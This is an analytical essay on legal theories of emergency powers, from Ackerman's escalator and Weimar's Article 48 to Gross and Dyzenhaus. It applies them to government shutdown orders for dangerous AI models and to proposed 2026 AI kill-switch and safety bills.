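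Ackerman would also make the security services compensate innocent people caught up in mass arrests, using money from their own budgets. That would give officials a reason to work out quickly whom they had detained by mistake. Ackerman expects little generosity unless the rule is made in advance. Congress waited until 1988 to compensate Japanese Americans for their internment in the Second World War, when it granted each surviving internee $20,000. Discounted to 1945 at 5 percent interest, that is $3.36 for each day of a two-year confinement.

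The compensation rule may be the easiest part of the scheme to apply to an AI shutdown. Ackerman's votes are two months apart, so after the first vote the order in the invented case could have lasted well past day 12, when the power companies finished their repairs. If the ministry had owed the developer and its customers money for each extra day, someone there would have been tracking the repairs. But having to pay might also make a minister hesitate to sign a justified order, so the law might have to exempt the first few days from compensation.

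Ackerman gives courts a smaller role than many lawyers would like. He doubts that judges can usefully review the first declaration of emergency just after an attack. Their main task would come later, if a president lost a vote to renew the emergency powers and refused to give them up. Judges would then only need to rule, for example, that the vote was 75 to 25 when the law required 80 to 20, which anyone could verify.

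### What counts as an emergency

Ackerman would allow a declaration of emergency only after an actual attack that kills large numbers of civilians and threatens to recur, because politicians can't invent a major attack. He rejects the looser standard of a "clear and present danger". He argues that security services always describe the threats they see as serious, and that their reports are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a president is raising a false alarm.

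This makes the scheme awkward for a technological crisis, where the most useful order may come before any harm. If a laboratory finds that an unreleased model can design a dangerous virus, there has been no attack, so there is no emergency under Ackerman's rule. A legislature could drop the requirement of an attack, but it would need some other protection against false alarms, such as requiring a test result that experts outside the government can reproduce.

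Ackerman worries less about emergency powers in epidemics and natural disasters. Governments may seize property or impose quarantines, but he thinks officials are unlikely to treat the people affected as political enemies, so he puts speed first. A shutdown order against an AI company seems to carry a similarly low risk unless the government dislikes the company. He also leaves open whether the escalator would suit a conventional war, so it offers less to people who think AI competition already resembles one.

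### What constitutions provide

Few countries have anything like Ackerman's scheme. Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the emergency provisions of 351 past and present constitutions with an index that runs from 0, for the tightest limits on the executive, to 1, for no effective limits. It has six elements:

1. who can declare an emergency
2. who must approve the declaration
3. which conditions justify it
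4. whether the government can dissolve parliament during it
5. whether it can suspend basic rights
6. whether it can censor the media and take property without proper compensation

Three of these six describe how hard it is to start a state of emergency, and the other three describe what the government gains from one. Bjørnskov and Voigt weight all six equally because they know of no accepted theory of which matters most.

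They then used cluster analysis, a statistical method for sorting similar cases together, and settled on six families.

| Family | Constitutions | Average score | Typical feature | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic security | 94 | 0.36 | Internal security can justify an emergency; the legislature approves | Poland 1997, Kenya 2010 |
| Middle of the road | 73 | 0.33 | Close to average on most elements | Spain 1978, Finland 1999 |
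| Serious on rights | 45 | 0.26 | Little power to suspend rights | Denmark 1953, United States 1789 |
| Current design | 50 | 0.34 | Many fairly recent texts; vague conditions for declaring an emergency | Russia 1993, Ukraine 1996 |
| Strong legislature | 53 | 0.23 | The legislature declares the emergency | West Germany 1949, South Africa 1996 |
| Rights suspenders | 36 | 0.49 | Rights are easy to suspend | France 1958, Morocco 2011 |

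The families are only rough groupings. Hungary's 2011 constitution is in the "strong legislature" family, although its score of 0.71 is about three times the family's average. Democracies and autocracies have the same average score, 0.31. This counts against the idea that the constitutional text itself restrains governments, though autocrats may simply ignore limits that democratic governments respect.

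Constitutions have given executives more emergency power over time. Ghana's score on the index rose from 0.14 in its independence constitution of 1957 to 0.51 in 1969, which Bjørnskov and Voigt consider typical of former colonies. Yet some of the protections Ackerman recommends have also spread. In 1979, just under 19 percent of constitutions limited an emergency to a set period and required the legislature's approval for an extension; by 2017, almost 36 percent did. The index does not count such time limits, so a country whose legislature already approves emergencies could adopt Ackerman's whole escalator without changing its score.

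Some scholars doubt that any emergency clause is wise. Katz and McCubbins argue in *Constitutions of Exception* that clauses allowing governments to suspend the constitution threaten democratic stability. How governments behave once they hold such powers is a separate question from what the texts allow.

### Would politicians adopt such a law?

Vermeule (2006), in *Self-Defeating Proposals*, objects that Ackerman's account of the problem undermines his solution. If politicians exploit panic and presidents cling to power, they will not pass a law that stops them from doing so. If they were public-spirited enough to pass such a law, they would hardly need it.

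Ackerman's best answer is that legislators should act in a period of calm, when they can foresee the next panic without yet feeling it. A party that expects to lose office also has a selfish reason to limit powers that its rivals will inherit. He thinks a president might accept the limits as part of a bargain. Congress repealed an earlier detention law in 1971. If the courts rejected the president's claim to detain citizens on his own authority, he would therefore have to ask Congress for the power, and Congress could attach conditions.

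The record in the United States supports Vermeule. When Congress wrote the National Emergencies Act in the 1970s, it rejected an amendment that would have ended an emergency after thirty days unless Congress voted to extend it. Congress has not adopted Ackerman's framework in the two decades since he proposed it. South Africa is the counterexample, but its constitution-makers had lived through years of emergency rule under apartheid. Countries may bind themselves only after a bad experience, which for AI would mean passing the law after the first disaster.

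Even if Congress passed the escalator as a statute, a bare majority that lacked the 80 votes for an extension might repeal the 80-vote rule instead, and the president would presumably sign the repeal. Congress would at least have to do this in public, which offers some protection, but less than a constitutional amendment would.

A small blocking minority could also be wrong. In *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, Vermeule argues more generally that constitutional precautions neglect tradeoffs, because biases appear on every side of an issue. The escalator guards against a majority that exaggerates the danger, but much less against 21 members who underestimate it or demand a favour for their votes. Ackerman accepts some of this risk, and says anyone who finds his timetable too fast can slow it down or lower the final threshold.

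### A time apart from the constitution

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) object to Ackerman on moral as well as practical grounds. They accuse him of creating "bracketed times and spaces" in which a country can do terrible things without thinking of itself as terrible. Once the emergency ended, its abuses would count as exceptions with little bearing on ordinary law. They believe constitutional law needs to preserve the memory of how officials and judges justified a great wrong, because that memory helps prevent another.

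They also find the proposal vague. Ackerman writes mostly about detention but sometimes seems to allow an open-ended list of other measures, and he does not settle who would choose them or when. That gap would matter a great deal for AI, since "emergency measures" could mean switching off one model, seizing a data centre or reading a company's messages.

Tribe and Gudridge would rather work within existing law. They disagree with some of the US Supreme Court's Cold War decisions on domestic security, but they think that over about twenty years of these cases the Court developed useful ways to argue about rights in times of danger.

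Ackerman replies in *This Is Not a War* (2004) that courts may protect individuals but will not stop a president from calling the crisis a war. During the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused every case that challenged the war's constitutionality. President George W. Bush told Americans they could treat terrorism as either a crime or a war, and Ackerman believes most people will choose war if those are the only choices. A "war on terrorism" has no enemy who can surrender, so the powers it justifies have no natural end. A state of emergency would give presidents a third choice that has a built-in end.

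That is a good reason to have the third choice available, but governments don't have to take it. A review of Ackerman's later book on the subject in the New York Review of Books objects that his plan would leave officials free to claim extraordinary powers under other laws. In the Pentagon's AI strategy, for example, Hegseth invoked war without declaring an emergency, so Ackerman's escalator would never have started.

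Ackerman also addresses the worry that a ready-made emergency system will tempt officials to use it for moderate crises, until emergency rule becomes normal. He replies that leaving matters to judges worked tolerably when serious emergencies came once or twice in a lifetime, because courts had decades to repair the damage. If attacks come every few years, each bad precedent will still be in force when the next attack comes. His argument depends on that forecast, and the United States has had no attack on the scale of September 11 since he made it.

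### Emergency powers for reform

Ackerman wants emergencies to end with the old order intact, but Chachko and Linos (2024), in *Emergency Powers for Good*, defend a few emergency measures that change it. They point out that governments already use emergency powers far outside national security, to rescue companies or rebuild economies, and that such measures are often meant to last. Under the usual legal test, a measure must be necessary and proportionate to restoring normal conditions, so one designed to transform those conditions can't pass.

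The proposed test would keep the requirements of a severe crisis, a clear procedure and a time limit, but replace necessity and proportionality with two others. The measure must have broad support across party lines and institutions. However popular it is, it must also not disproportionately burden vulnerable groups, even indirectly. Courts in stable democracies would apply the test. President Trump's use of emergency powers to fund a border wall fails it, as does President Biden's plan to forgive student loans. President Bush's 2008 rescue of the car industry passes. So do several European Union measures, which won unanimous or near-unanimous support from 27 governments with very different politics.

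Kevin Schmidt and Thomas Kimbrell of the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which campaigns for limited government, consider this an argument for a benevolent dictator. In *Unlawful Actions for Good* they write that agreement in a crisis is often illusory, because frightened people accept measures they would otherwise oppose and critics fall silent. They also question the car rescue, since the Senate had voted down a bill to fund it and many Republicans opposed it. Congress had refused money for the border wall too, so they cannot see why one measure would be justified and the other would not.

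Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, answer that the car rescue had the support of the sitting president, the president-elect and the leaders of both parties, which the wall never had. They rely on the rule about vulnerable groups to catch a consensus driven by fear, and on the time limit to keep it from becoming entrenched. I think Schmidt and Kimbrell have the stronger argument about the rescue in only one respect. A test that counts the support of party leaders but overlooks a failed Senate vote is less exacting than Chachko and Linos claim. The time limit is also weaker than it sounds, since it can end the government's authority to spend money but cannot recover money already spent.

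A 90-day shutdown of an AI model would raise few of these problems, because the government can reverse it. A minister who used the same emergency to set up permanent licensing for AI models would be attempting the kind of change that Chachko and Linos have in mind. They would ask whether the opposition supported it at the time. Schmidt and Kimbrell would tell the minister to introduce a bill, which should pass quickly if the opposition did support the licensing.

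## The case that only politics can restrain the executive

Ackerman's plan depends on politicians agreeing to bind themselves, and Vermeule doubts they will. Some writers go further and argue that in a serious emergency legal limits restrain a government very little, however well they are drafted, but they draw different conclusions from this. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933, thought an emergency reveals who really rules. Vermeule and Eric Posner, another American law professor, think public opinion restrains a president better than judges do. Oren Gross, also a law professor, wants officials who break the law in a crisis to admit it and let the public judge them.

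A secret technical threat is a hard case for all of them. Suppose a security agency finds that a frontier model can break into the control systems of most hospitals. Publishing the evidence would help attackers, so only about forty officials know why the government wants the model offline.

### Schmitt and the exception

Schmitt wrote in 1922 that "sovereign is he who decides on the exception". He used "exception" to mean a situation so far from normal that ordinary law no longer fits it. Legal rules depend on roughly normal conditions, and nobody can list in advance all the ways those conditions might collapse or the measures that would restore them. So a constitution can at most specify who will act. That person decides both whether an exception exists and what to do about it.

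This rules out accountability in Bovens's sense, because no court or parliament can impose consequences on someone who may suspend it. A ruler might still lose the support of the army or the public, but would owe neither an explanation. In the hospital case, whoever controls the government would decide that the threat is an exception, and nobody else would have a right to see the evidence.

Schmitt's premise about foresight is plausible for technology, as the weakness of California's computing threshold suggests. But a legislature can decide who must confirm an emergency declaration and when it expires, as Canada's did, even if it doesn't know what the next danger will be. Schmitt could reply that in an extreme case the ruler will ignore those rules too. The constitution he lived under offers a test of that prediction.

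### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

The Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, adopted its constitution in 1919. Article 48 let the president take whatever measures were necessary when public security and order were seriously disturbed or endangered, and use troops if needed. He could suspend seven basic rights, including personal liberty, free speech and property. He had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, immediately and withdraw the measures if it told him to. The article set no time limit and left the details to a later law, which the Reichstag never passed.

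Friedrich Ebert, the Weimar Republic's first president, used Article 48 of the constitution 136 times by the usual count, against uprisings from the left and right and during the hyperinflation of 1923. Parliamentary government survived. His successor, Paul von Hindenburg, used the article to govern without a parliamentary majority. In July 1930 the Reichstag rejected the budget of his chancellor, Heinrich Brüning, so Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag voted to revoke the decree, as Article 48 allowed. Hindenburg then used a different article to dissolve the Reichstag, and issued a revised decree before a new one could meet. In the September election the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107.

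| Year | Laws passed by the Reichstag | Emergency decrees |
|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 98 | 5 |
| 1931 | 34 | 44 |
| 1932 | 5 | 66 |

The Reichstag could have kept voting down decrees, but each vote risked another election and more Nazi seats, so the Social Democrats mostly tolerated Brüning. In July 1932 his successor, Franz von Papen, used Article 48 to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state. Schmitt helped defend the takeover in court.

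On 28 February 1933, the day after a fire in the Reichstag building, Hindenburg signed a decree for Hitler's new government that suspended all seven rights "until further notice". The decree stayed in force until 1945. In March the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. It passed the Act as a constitutional amendment, not under Article 48, but by then the police had used the February decree to arrest many of the Communist deputies who would have voted against it.

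Historians disagree about how much to blame the presidential powers. In the 1950s Karl Dietrich Bracher argued that government by decree from 1930 was already a stage in the destruction of democracy, because it let the parties avoid compromise and moved power to the circle around Hindenburg. Werner Conze thought that the parties had become unable to govern before then, and that Brüning was trying to run a state the Reichstag had abandoned. Ebert's record supports Conze, since the same clause did far less damage under a president who wanted parliament to succeed. But a parliament can hardly check a president who may dissolve it for trying, and for that reason the events of July 1930 support Bracher. West Germany dealt with that weakness in 1968 by prohibiting the dissolution of parliament during a state of defence, its emergency regime for war.

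Hindenburg decided on the exception, much as Schmitt's theory predicts, but he also followed the letter of the constitution. He withdrew the decree after the vote and used his legal power to dissolve parliament. A president who cared nothing for the law would not have needed to do that, so a constitution without this loophole might have restrained him, at least for a while.

### Courts and legislatures that come too late

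Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, keep Schmitt's claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis but drop most of his philosophy. They compare the American government's responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. They argue that legislators have little reason to prepare before a crisis, because no group yet knows what it stands to gain, and that once the crisis starts, legislators are too numerous and too slow to manage it.

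The executive therefore begins by stretching old laws. In 2008 officials rescued the insurer AIG under a 1932 statute that authorised loans, by structuring what was in effect a purchase as a loan. Next the executive asks the legislature for new powers. As Posner and Vermeule put it, the executive asks to take three steps forward and Congress lets it take two. The Treasury's first proposal for spending $700 billion on bad mortgage assets would have barred all court review. The House voted down one version, and the final law added oversight and released the money in stages. But the Treasury got the core of what it wanted and some powers it had not requested, such as the power to buy shares in distressed firms.

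Judges act later still, because they must wait for someone to sue. By then the measure has usually worked or failed. They also know less than the officials they are reviewing and fear being seen to obstruct a rescue. Even a court that is right about the law may lack the public support to overrule the government while people are afraid. So judges defer. In an earlier book, *Terror in the Balance*, Posner and Vermeule argue that they should, because the executive is better placed to weigh security against liberty.

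*Foolish Deference*, the Brennan Center's critical review of that book, lists three objections that the book addresses: that frightened governments panic, that they make minorities bear the burden, and that each emergency permanently increases executive power. The reviewer finds the book's answers cogent but expects many readers to come away with "a queasy feeling".

Posner and Vermeule say they would have been proved wrong if, for example, Congress had rejected the bailout altogether or responded to September 11 by restricting the president's power in future emergencies. Congress did neither, but two American crises are a narrow basis for a claim about legislatures in general. Canada's Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988, when there was no emergency, and the government followed the Act's timetable in 2022.

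Speed also may not require so much discretion. Stephen Holmes points out in *In Case of Emergency* (2009) that emergency manuals consist largely of rules written in advance, such as putting on your own oxygen mask before helping your children. People follow such rules because there is no time to think. Zachary Fine, writing in the New Statesman about President Trump's border-wall emergency, suggested that legislatures could set up small emergency committees that vote instantly, since technology can now reach their members anywhere.

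Even if Posner and Vermeule are right about Congress and the courts, their theory does not imply a dictatorship. Philip Wallach, who wrote a book on the 2008 rescue, agrees that officials found legal authority wherever they could. But he says this hardly produced "a charismatic plebiscitary leader" (quoted in The New Rambler's *Review of To the Edge*).

### The president's need to be believed

If judges and legislators do so little, something else must explain why presidents hold back. In *The Credible Executive*, Posner and Vermeule (2007) point to the need for credibility, because a president who loses the public's trust will struggle to get money and legal authority from Congress. They call an executive well-motivated if he chooses the policies that voters would choose if they knew what he knows. An executive with worse motives can make the same speeches, so voters have trouble telling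 the two apart and may give power to the wrong president or deny it to one who would have used it well.

Results help surprisingly little. Suppose voters think a leader is equally likely to be honest or self-serving. An honest leader's policies prevent an attack in 95 percent of years, and a self-serving leader's in 90 percent. After a year without an attack, the chance that the leader is honest has risen only from 50 to 51 percent:

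0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

Now suppose that 80 percent of honest leaders would appoint a political opponent to a post with access to the secrets, but only 20 percent of self-serving leaders would, because they have more to hide. Voters who see such an appointment can raise their estimate that the leader is honest to 80 percent. The appointment is informative because it is riskier for a self-serving leader than for an honest one.

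Franklin Roosevelt made this kind of appointment when he put the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox in charge of the army and navy. Both supported the war, but they could have exposed Roosevelt if he had misused it. George H. W. Bush gained credibility in 1990 and 1991 when foreign governments with no stake in his political success backed his plan to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. Bill Clinton had much less credibility when he ordered strikes on al-Qaeda in 1998, three days after admitting to an affair he had denied, and opponents accused him of trying to distract the public.

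Posner and Vermeule also suggest independent commissions, more open decision-making and strict liability, which would make the executive pay for abuses even when nobody was at fault. All of these reduce the president's control. In the hospital case, the minister could show the evidence to opposition leaders and an outside panel of engineers. That might reassure people who will never see the evidence, provided they trust the panel.

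But if the government keeps the shutdown itself secret, voters will not learn that the minister consulted no opponents, and so cannot punish the government for it at an election. Posner and Vermeule answer that most secrets come out eventually, and that presidents care how history will judge them. But under American law, presidential papers generally become public after twelve years, when the president has left office and voters can no longer punish him. And a minister responsible for one obscure shutdown may not expect historians to take an interest.

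Elections can also encourage overreaction. In *Overreacting and Posturing*, Bils sets out a model in which leaders, including some who know very little, exaggerate their response to a crisis so that voters will think them well informed. Judd (2017) similarly warns that electoral pressure can push a president who is skilled at, say, military diplomacy into unilateral action. These models are theoretical and do not show how often this happens. But the incentive would be strong in the hospital case, because a minister who shut down a harmless model would look decisive and voters could not see that it was a false alarm.

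### Breaking the law and admitting it

In *Chaos and Rules*, Gross (2003) also expects governments to do whatever they think a crisis requires. Unlike Posner and Vermeule, he does not want judges to relax the law for governments, because powers that become lawful in an emergency tend to stay lawful afterwards. Under his proposal, an official who believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, but must openly admit that it was illegal. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to ratify the act.

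Gross separates whether an act will work from whether it is wrong. His example is a prisoner who has planted a bomb in a shopping mall. If torture were the only way to find the bomb, the police would probably use it. In Gross's view it would still be wrong and illegal, and the officers could not know in advance whether the public would forgive them. He expects this uncertainty to make officials hesitate except when the stakes are very high.

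His best historical case is that of Captain George Little. During hostilities with France around 1800, Congress authorised the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams ordered captains to seize ships coming from them as well. Little captured one, the Flying Fish, sailing under a Danish flag. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the president's order could not make the seizure legal, and Little had to pay damages. Congress reimbursed him in 1807. A court also fined General Andrew Jackson $1,000 for ignoring a judge's order in New Orleans in 1815 and jailing the judge. Congress took 29 years to repay him.

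Voters can also ratify the act by re-electing the official, prosecutors by declining to bring charges, or a president by granting a pardon. The act can still remain illegal, and its victims may receive compensation. Gross thinks this arrangement would also free judges to protect rights fully, since a strict ruling would not leave the country defenceless.

In the hospital case, a minister with no legal power over the model would order it offline anyway and tell the public that the order was illegal. The minister could not give the full reasons until the hospitals had repaired their systems, so the public's judgement would have to wait. That seems tolerable if repairs take two weeks, but less so if they take three years. Somebody would also have to decide when the reasons could be released. Gross concedes in a footnote that officials could ignore the duty of candour as well as the law. Thomas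 Jefferson, whom he treats as a forerunner, believed that the Louisiana Purchase went beyond the constitution, but said so in a private letter.

Officials can also take the easier option of claiming that they acted legally. Gross notes that since Abraham Lincoln, people arguing for emergency power in the United States have always claimed that the constitution already gives it to the president. A minister who can stretch an old statute to cover an action has little reason to admit breaking the law.

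Even when an official admits acting outside the law, ratification may be easy to win if the action succeeded. In September 2008 the Treasury guaranteed money-market funds with the Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created in the 1930s to steady the dollar. According to Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, even academics who insist on strict legality barely criticised this, and people are likely to accept improvisations that succeed. Congress did, however, bar the Treasury from using the Stabilization Fund for such guarantees again.

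A public that judges officials by results may reward a reckless one who was lucky and ruin a careful one who was not. Gross admits that the government almost automatically covers the costs when officials lose lawsuits over constitutional violations, but he argues that this does not undermine the basic logic of personal liability. Yet liability will deter few officials if the government nearly always pays for them.

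### Dyzenhaus and the legal black hole

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus opposes all these views. He uses "black hole" for an area where the executive faces no legal limits, and "grey hole" for one where limits exist but are too weak to matter. He considers grey holes worse, because they let a government look lawful while doing as it likes. Posner and Vermeule accept that emergency law contains both, but they think some mix is inevitable and see no use in asking which is better.

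In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), Dyzenhaus argues that legislatures can do better. He holds that legality requires officials to justify their actions to an independent body that can test their reasons, and does not require anyone to foresee every danger. If ordinary courts cannot handle secret evidence, a legislature can design a body that can. He cites Britain's Special Immigration Appeals Commission, which hears challenges to deportations ordered on national security grounds. Parliament created it in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found the previous procedure inadequate. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues on behalf of the person facing deportation, who may not see it.

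A similar panel that included engineers could examine the hospital evidence within days. This deals with secrecy better than an election does, because someone outside the ministry would learn the facts while they still mattered. But special advocates generally cannot discuss the case with the people they represent once they have seen the secret material, so they may miss an innocent explanation. Posner and Vermeule would also expect the panel to defer to the agency, as courts do.

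Dyzenhaus argues against Gross that officials will not stay outside the law for long. They feel what he calls a "compulsion of legality", a need to show legal authority for what they do. This can lead a government and legislature to build real controls, or lead government lawyers to interpret the law until it permits almost anything. Hindenburg's response to the Reichstag in July 1930 was much closer to the second.

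## The case against governing technology by emergency

Schmitt, Posner and Vermeule, Gross, and Dyzenhaus disagree about who can restrain a government in an emergency. Other critics object to treating a long-lasting problem as an emergency at all. AI may stay dangerous for decades, and a country that spends decades under emergency rule has in effect changed its form of government. These critics would rather speed up the ordinary legal process.

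### Danger without an end

In his 1941 article "The Garrison State", the American political scientist Harold Lasswell suggested that permanent danger might be moving the world towards states in which "specialists on violence", such as soldiers and police, held the most power. Bombers had made every civilian a target, so preparing for war would come to involve factories, schools and newspapers, and officers would have to learn management and propaganda. Rulers would replace elections, in which people form opinions, with plebiscites that only display unity. They would rely on war scares to keep the public willing to consume less. Lasswell offered this as a possibility to guard against, not a firm forecast.

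The Cold War was a good test of Lasswell's idea, and the United States came through forty years of nuclear threat without becoming a garrison state. Aaron Friedberg, in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), credits Americans' distrust of central government, which limited taxes, conscription and industrial planning. So lasting danger isn't enough to produce a garrison state. But if Friedberg is right, the country avoided becoming one because people kept objecting to what the government asked for, as critics of emergency government do now.

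Critics today make the less dramatic complaint that emergency powers are too broad and are used for routine policy. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, points out that American presidents get their emergency powers mainly from Congress, not from the Constitution. That should make the powers easier to limit, but the legal scholars Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many have become "near-blank checks" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts 50 active national emergencies, compared with four in 1976. An essay on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argues that officials now present routine policy in "the language of imminent threat".

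### Why speed favours the executive

William Scheuerman's *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004) explains the growth of executive power without assuming that anyone planned it. In the traditional separation of powers, legislatures make general rules for the future, courts judge past actions, and the executive acts in the present. Legislators could work slowly because a good law would suit its subject for many years. As technology and markets change faster, statutes go out of date sooner. The legislature must then keep amending them or, more often, leave the details to the executive, which can act faster.

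Each such decision may be sensible, but together they move most rule-making to the executive. Scheuerman wants to reform legislatures so that they can work in a faster society.

Speeding up debate would be a poor reform if Hamilton was right that disagreement makes legislators careful. Governments could save more time after the vote, when an agency may spend years turning a general duty into rules a company can follow.

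### Practising for emergencies

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, rejects the assumption that emergencies leave no time to think. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she argues that leaders use this assumption to make citizens give up their own judgement. Her best-known counterexample is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. A trained bystander already knows where to press and how fast, because doctors debated the technique years ago and the bystander has practised it. Scarry also describes communities in Saskatchewan that agree in advance how to help one another, and Switzerland's shelters, which have room for nearly the whole population. She contrasts these with nuclear weapons, which a president can launch without anyone else's consent.

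Stephen Holmes made a similar point about emergency manuals. Scarry adds that ordinary citizens can practise the procedure, so a fast response does not require a powerful commander. Hospitals can practise working on paper while their computers are down, developers can practise withdrawing a model, and legislatures can practise assembling for an urgent vote. In the invented case, the developer took six hours to switch off the model and the power companies took 12 days to finish their repairs. Drills might have shortened both without giving the minister more power.

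Resuscitation is an easy case, however, because hearts stop in similar ways and doctors have seen it happen many thousands of times. Nobody has such experience with a new AI capability, and a well-practised response to the wrong danger could make things worse. Scarry's approach probably suits the effects of an AI attack better than the attack itself, because some of those effects, such as hospitals losing power, have happened before from other causes.

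### Emergency powers before an emergency

On 16 October 2026, Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, argued in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* that fear of catastrophic or even existential risks from AI threatens to make emergency powers normal before any emergency occurs. Four days later, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, he turned to "kill switches" for shutting down AI models. He wrote that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

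A feared catastrophe is a worse basis for emergency power than an actual one because it is hard to say when the danger has passed. After an earthquake, officials can count the buildings that still need repair. If a government has emergency powers to prevent an AI disaster and no disaster comes, it can say that the powers are working. Ackerman's rule that emergency powers require an actual attack would avoid this problem, but it is poorly suited to AI.

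Frazier accepts that the danger is real. In an earlier essay, *The End of the AI Binary* (2026), he wrote that the public does not need immediate access to AI tools with very sophisticated hacking abilities, but does need working hospitals, dams and banks. He wanted Congress to require the government to vet such tools before release. He said the law should have sunset clauses and regular reviews, because a permanent system would "calcify around yesterday's threat models".

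Frazier objected to a president doing this alone. He argued that Congress did not have AI vetting in mind when it wrote emergency laws such as the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industrial production. He relied on Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 opinion in the case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Frazier added that Congress had held dozens of hearings on AI and chosen not to act, and that "inaction is not an invitation for a presidential response".

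Jackson's opinion is less helpful to Frazier on that point. Jackson distinguished between a Congress that opposes the president and one that has said nothing, and wrote that in the second case congressional inertia may sometimes "enable, if not invite" a president to act independently. Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes before Truman seized the mills, but it had mostly been silent on AI. A court might still agree with Frazier, but the safest way for Congress to keep a president from improvising is to pass a law.

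### Faster ordinary law

In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026), Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, set out what Congress might pass. She wrote on 30 November that "the AI emergency is upon us", so she shares the alarm of people who want emergency powers, but nearly all her proposals are for ordinary legislation.

Congress has usually written broad laws and left independent agencies to fill in the details. Kornbluh thinks this approach was already too slow, and that the Supreme Court has since made it unreliable. The Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, and has told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of the law. A vague statute now gives the president more influence over the agency and gives companies more to argue about in court. She therefore wants Congress to write specific duties into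 the law, such as reporting safety incidents and keeping a working off switch.

Companies would also have to prove to independent testers that a model meets safety standards, much as drug makers must prove that a medicine works. An expert agency with its own source of funds would oversee them. If the agency missed a deadline, default rules in the statute would take effect automatically. Citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules even if a president chose not to.

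None of the federal proposals she cites had become law by early December 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Make developers of the most powerful systems able to slow, suspend or shut them down | In the House since 23 July |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Set federal safety standards, with testing, incident reports and liability | Discussion draft, 2 December |
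| Sanders and Casar's bill | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new department sets rules | Public since 23 September |
| Senator Mark Kelly's framework | Give agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each | Framework |

Ted Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants to pass the Kill Switch Act before the new Congress meets in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House* (2026). If he fails, he will have to reintroduce it, because unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. The SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor but is still at the comment stage. Kornbluh describes Sanders and Casar's bill as a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes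 the wider ban in the table and says the bill is unlikely to pass.

Two of these bills also contain emergency powers. The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Representative Sara Jacobs promises that the SAFE AI Act will include "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", in her office's statement *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

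### How a default rule works

Kornbluh's model for default rules is American hazardous waste law. In 1976 Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency 18 months to write its main rules, but attached no consequence to missing the deadline. The agency took about three and a half years. In 1984 Congress set a series of new deadlines for rules on how companies must treat waste before burying it. If the agency had no rule for a particular waste by May 1990, nobody could bury that waste. Lawyers call such a provision a "hammer". The agency issued the last set of rules on the day they were due, though it allowed extra time where treatment plants were scarce. It also had more experience by then, so the hammer may not be the only reason it met the deadline.

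A similar law for AI might give an agency 180 days to write safeguards for models that can break into industrial control systems. The law would name a standard test for that ability. From day 181 until the agency's rules took effect, developers could supply new models with that ability only to customers whose identities they had checked. Kornbluh suggests such identity checks, which banks already make.

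Suppose the agency is late and finishes its rules on day 540, while a company has a dangerous model ready on day 200.

| Type of law | What happens on day 200 | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline only | The company may sell the model to anyone | The company |
| Emergency power | A minister may restrict the release or allow it | The minister |
| Deadline with a default rule | The company may supply only customers it has checked | The legislature, before day 0 |

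The default rule protects the public 340 days earlier than the deadline alone. It may also work sooner than an emergency power, because nobody has to notice an attack, persuade a minister and draft an order first. In the invented case, the security agency needed three weeks to work out what the intruders were doing. Under a default rule, the intruders would have had to pass an identity check before using the model. A determined foreign agency could probably pass the check using a false identity, but that would be slower and riskier.

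Frazier worries that officials will use emergency powers too readily, while Kornbluh complains that the Trump administration does too little about AI. A default rule helps with both problems because it applies whatever the administration wants, and a minister cannot exempt a friendly company or single out a critic.

The executive would still have some influence, because the agency could replace the default with weak rules of its own. Congress could prevent this by setting minimum requirements in the statute. An administration could also keep the default in force by missing the deadline on purpose. That would do little damage if the default were an identity check, but a total ban on release would let officials stop an industry by doing nothing. Yet companies will press the agency to finish if the default is strict. If it is milder than the rules they expect, they gain from delay.

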